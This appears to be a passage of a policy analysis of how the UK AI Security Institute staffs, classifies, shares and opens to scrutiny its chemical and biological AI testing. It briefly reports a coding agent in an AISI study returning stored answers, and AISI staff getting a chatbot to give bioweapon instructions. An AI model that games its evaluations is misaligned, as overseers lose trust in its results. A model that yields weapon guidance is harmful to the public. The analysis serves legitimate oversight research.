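AISI is recruiting people with many of these skills. In August 2026 it advertised for a virologist and a specialist in biological AI models. The virologist post, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, requires a PhD in virology, microbiology or a related field, or equivalent practical experience. It also requires experience of biosecurity risk assessment and the ability to tell theoretical risks from practical ones. The virologist will design tests, write scoring rules and look for false alarms. The other job requires hands-on experience with biological AI models, programming skills and enough knowledge of biology to tell whether a result makes sense.

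Both adverts list experience in or with Dstl, the MOD or UKHSA only among the things strong candidates "may also have". The virologist advert also puts wet-lab experience and knowledge of biological weapons issues in this list, so AISI is prepared to hire a virologist who has never worked on weapons. That makes sense if AISI can get this knowledge from colleagues or from elsewhere in government. The team already includes biosecurity experts and "long-standing CB policy specialists".

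Speed is the main argument for having these people in-house. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how little time outside testers can get. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. A government tester on a similar timetable would have little time to arrange to borrow a scientist from another agency.

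Hiring specialists doesn't replace access to a laboratory, however. The advertised jobs are mainly office-based, and the AI Security Institute expects its biological-models specialist to use "external wet-lab collaborations" where appropriate. Those could be with Dstl, a university or a private company. A few recruits also can't easily replace an organisation that has studied chemical and biological defence for decades and has access to classified work on it.

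Chemistry may be where AISI needs the most help. The August adverts mention virologists and bacteriologists on the team but no chemists, although an earlier advert for a co-lead did mention chemists. Both vacancies are in biology, as is most of the October research. The staff list may be incomplete, but if AISI is short of chemists, Dstl is an obvious place to find people who understand chemical weapons.

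## How sensitive findings are handled and who can check them

AISI's chemical and biological work involves hazardous science, intelligence about possible attackers, and confidential details of companies' unreleased models. Each could do a different kind of harm if it leaked, so each needs different protection.

The hazardous science includes test questions, correct answers, marking guides and any dangerous advice a model gave. It is dangerous whoever wrote it, and nobody can take it back once it is public. It is safest to share it only with the specialists who write, mark and check the tests.

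Intelligence is sensitive largely because of where it comes from. If a group learned that the government knew of its interest in a toxin, it could change its plans or look for an informer. Officials with the right clearance see intelligence if they need it for their work, and an AI company would normally see little of it. The UK government reported in 2025 that it had created an "all source" threat assessment for chemical, biological and radiological security, meaning it combines secret intelligence with other information. AISI's findings could plausibly feed into this assessment.

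Companies' confidential details include what an unreleased model can do, when it will come out and where its safeguards are weak. Rivals would like to know all of this, and attackers would like to know about the weaknesses. Much of this information becomes public when the model is released. AISI has a practical reason to protect it because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for access. However, AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

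### Clearance and classification

The UK government classifies its information in three tiers. OFFICIAL covers most government work, and officials mark the more sensitive part OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. SECRET is for information that needs protection from highly capable attackers, such as hostile states, and whose exposure could seriously damage defence or foreign relations. TOP SECRET is for information whose exposure could cause widespread loss of life or threaten the country's security.

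Security Check (SC) clearance involves checking a person's criminal record, credit history and any MI5 records. It allows regular access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. Developed Vetting (DV) adds a long interview about the person's life and a closer look at their finances, and allows regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material. People with either clearance can see only the information they need for their job.

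Both of the Chem-Bio jobs that AISI advertised in August 2026 require Security Check (SC) clearance and then Developed Vetting (DV). Applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years for SC and around ten for DV, and they must keep their clearance to keep the job. AISI's general terms, in the same adverts, require only a baseline check, with a preference for people eligible for counter-terrorist clearance. AISI also wants its virologist to be comfortable "working within sensitive or classified constraints where needed", but asks its specialist in biological models only for "appropriate discretion".

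Both application forms include a question about whether the applicant is a citizen of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. These countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so the question probably concerns access to shared intelligence, although the adverts don't explain it.

The DV requirement suggests that Chem-Bio staff can see TOP SECRET material. Their own results may not be TOP SECRET, since they may need the clearance mainly to talk to intelligence officers. The clearance would also make work with Dstl easier, because Dstl's scientists could discuss classified research with them. AISI has not disclosed how it classifies its results or whether the two organisations can read each other's files.

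### What AISI publishes and what it withholds

In its research agenda of May 2025, AISI disclosed less about its work on chemistry and biology than about its work on cyber and criminal misuse. The agenda lists dual-use science second among six priority risks, but AISI said in a footnote that it would give no details of that work there. For cyber misuse, AISI described its methods, said it had built more than 80 automated tests, and set out what it planned to study next. For criminal misuse, it included a sample question about embezzlement and the three categories it used to mark answers.

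Seven months later AISI published a good deal about chemistry and biology in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, including the experts' scores and the results of a study with novices. In a blog post introducing the report, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI explained that until then it had "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". It said it was publishing now because the public needed to understand how fast AI was developing. But the report is a "selection of aggregated testing results", and AISI withheld the names of some models, such as the better protected model in its safeguard tests, which it called "Model B".

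AISI's research agenda lists the rest of the UK government, the US government and "national security partners" as the main audiences for its findings, so American officials may know more about AISI's results than British MPs do.

Ministers also do not always disclose which models AISI has had early access to. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing "commercial and security sensitivities", and said that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

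Both progress reports on the Biological Security Strategy have a footnote about work too sensitive to disclose. The footnote is attached to a passage on how the risks to the UK are changing, not to the entries on AISI. It could therefore refer to undisclosed intelligence at least as easily as to undisclosed AI testing. The UK Government also says that it describes its actions "where possible", so a missing entry does not mean that nothing happened.

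### How one finding might lose detail

Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model with 80 beginners. Half use the model and half use only the internet. In the group with the model, 14 of 40 write a feasible plan for a hazardous experiment, compared with 4 of 40 in the other group. AISI might then write four versions of the result:

| Version | What it might contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full technical result | Every conversation, plan and mark, and the exact steps where the model helped | Nothing |
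| Briefing for cleared officials | Success rates of 35% and 10%, AISI's confidence in them, and intelligence on who might use such a model | The conversations and plans, so officials can't check the marking |
| Report for the developer | Harmful answers the model gave, and weaknesses in its safeguards | Intelligence, other companies' results and perhaps the test questions |
| Public sentence | "Beginners with a frontier model were more likely to write a feasible plan." | The numbers, the model's name and the type of experiment |

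The public sentence would be just as true if the success rates were 3% and 1%. It also doesn't show whether the developer has fixed the problem.

There is some public evidence for each stage. AISI has published summary results from a similar study. According to both August adverts, Chem-Bio staff write reports and briefings for senior decision-makers in government and "other trusted partners". AISI also lists sharing findings with developers among its main aims, and Xander Davies, who leads an AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that the companies try to fix the problems and report back. At the public stage, findings appear in the Trends Report.

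The order could differ in a real case: a developer might hear first if a release were days away.

 

Dstl's place in this sequence is not public. Its scientists might read the full result and check the marking, see only the briefing, or not see the finding at all.

### The case for outside checking, and the reply

Scientists normally find each other's mistakes by reading the methods and repeating the work. Secrecy prevents this, and mistakes in this field can be hard to spot. In AISI's study of coding agents, the researchers noticed that the agent had returned stored answers. If they had missed this and kept the study secret, ministers might have acted on a false alarm. It would be worse if a poor test made a dangerous model look safe.

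Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the partnership. If a minister says that AISI and Dstl "collaborate closely", nobody outside government can tell whether this means weekly joint work or an occasional phone call. AISI has an incentive to hold back results that would embarrass a company, because that company could deny AISI access to its next model. There is no public evidence that AISI has done so, but outsiders have no way to check.

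Publishing sensitive findings could help an attacker. A list of test questions with correct answers would be a partial guide to making a weapon. Naming the model with the weakest safeguards would show attackers which one to try, and describing what still stops beginners would show them what to work on. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test for later models. Even details that are harmless on their own can be revealing when combined.

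The risk of helping someone make a weapon is a good reason to withhold questions, answers and unfixed weaknesses. It is a much weaker reason to withhold how many people took part in a study, how many succeeded without AI, or whether anyone outside AISI checked the marking. Those facts seem unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, and without them readers can't judge how strong the evidence is.

Journalists have seen some of the work. In May 2026 The New York Times described AISI staff getting a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon, and agreed not to name the chatbot. The article shows that the safeguards failed, but readers can't tell from it whether the instructions would have worked.

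### Ways to check the work without publishing it

Scientists from outside AISI with the right clearance could read the full studies and publish a short verdict on the methods. Reviewers independent of the partnership would be hard to find, because many scientists who have both DV clearance and knowledge of chemical or biological weapons will have worked for Dstl or the MOD.

The chief scientific advisers' group on chemical, biological and radiological risks already gives "expert advice and challenge" on policy, and it could examine AISI's studies. But its members work for the government, so this would be an internal check, and the strategy reports don't mention AISI's results as part of the group's work.

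AISI could also publish its methods and withhold the dangerous content, as it did with the study of coding agents, which reported the number of attempts, the costs and the scores but left one of the three tools unnamed. For the novice study, AISI could publish the number of participants, both groups' success rates and a harmless sample task. This would take little effort and answer many of the scientific objections, though not the questions about Dstl.

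### Parliament and freedom of information

Parliament is the obvious body to check the partnership, but one of its committees had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. The Commons Business and Trade Committee, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the meeting in July 2026. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that AISI had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the request. AISI had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members were unavailable. Byrne asked for an answer by 15 September.

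The meeting was for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. The letter is therefore evidence that AISI was slow to answer Parliament, but not that it was hiding weapons research. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, announced that July, may explain some of the delay.

Searches found no published reply from AISI. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that advanced AI deserved "serious scrutiny", but he was answering a later letter about regulation and didn't mention the complaint. The witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, did appear in public on 13 October, alongside senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department. The next day the committee announced a long-term inquiry into AI safety, which it plans to conduct through visits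 and letters as well as hearings (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

The National Cyber Security Centre (2026), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote to the Treasury Committee about frontier AI models in July, and the committee published the letter in September. AISI could write a similar letter about its work with Dstl. In his February 2025 letter, Kyle promised to keep both Houses updated on AISI's work but set no timetable.

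Ministers can also release AISI's advice quickly when they want to. On 30 November 2026 Burnham read parts of AISI's letter about the dangers of AI to a parliamentary committee. He had received it the day before and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The government did so. However, the letter was a general warning, and it was the Prime Minister who decided to publish it.

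Ordinary select committees can hear evidence in private, but their members don't normally have security clearance. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, is better suited to examining AISI's most sensitive results. But it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, and the agreement with the Prime Minister that partly sets its remit would probably need to change to cover AISI's testing.

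Members of the public can request information from both AISI and Dstl under the Freedom of Information Act. The government can refuse for reasons of national security, defence or commercial interests, but it must weigh secrecy against the public interest. It doesn't have to do this under the exemption for information from or about MI5, GCHQ and similar bodies, but Dstl is not one of those bodies. A request for test results would almost certainly fail. A request for the date the partnership began or the number of Dstl staff involved would have a better chance, although the government can sometimes refuse even to confirm that it holds the information.
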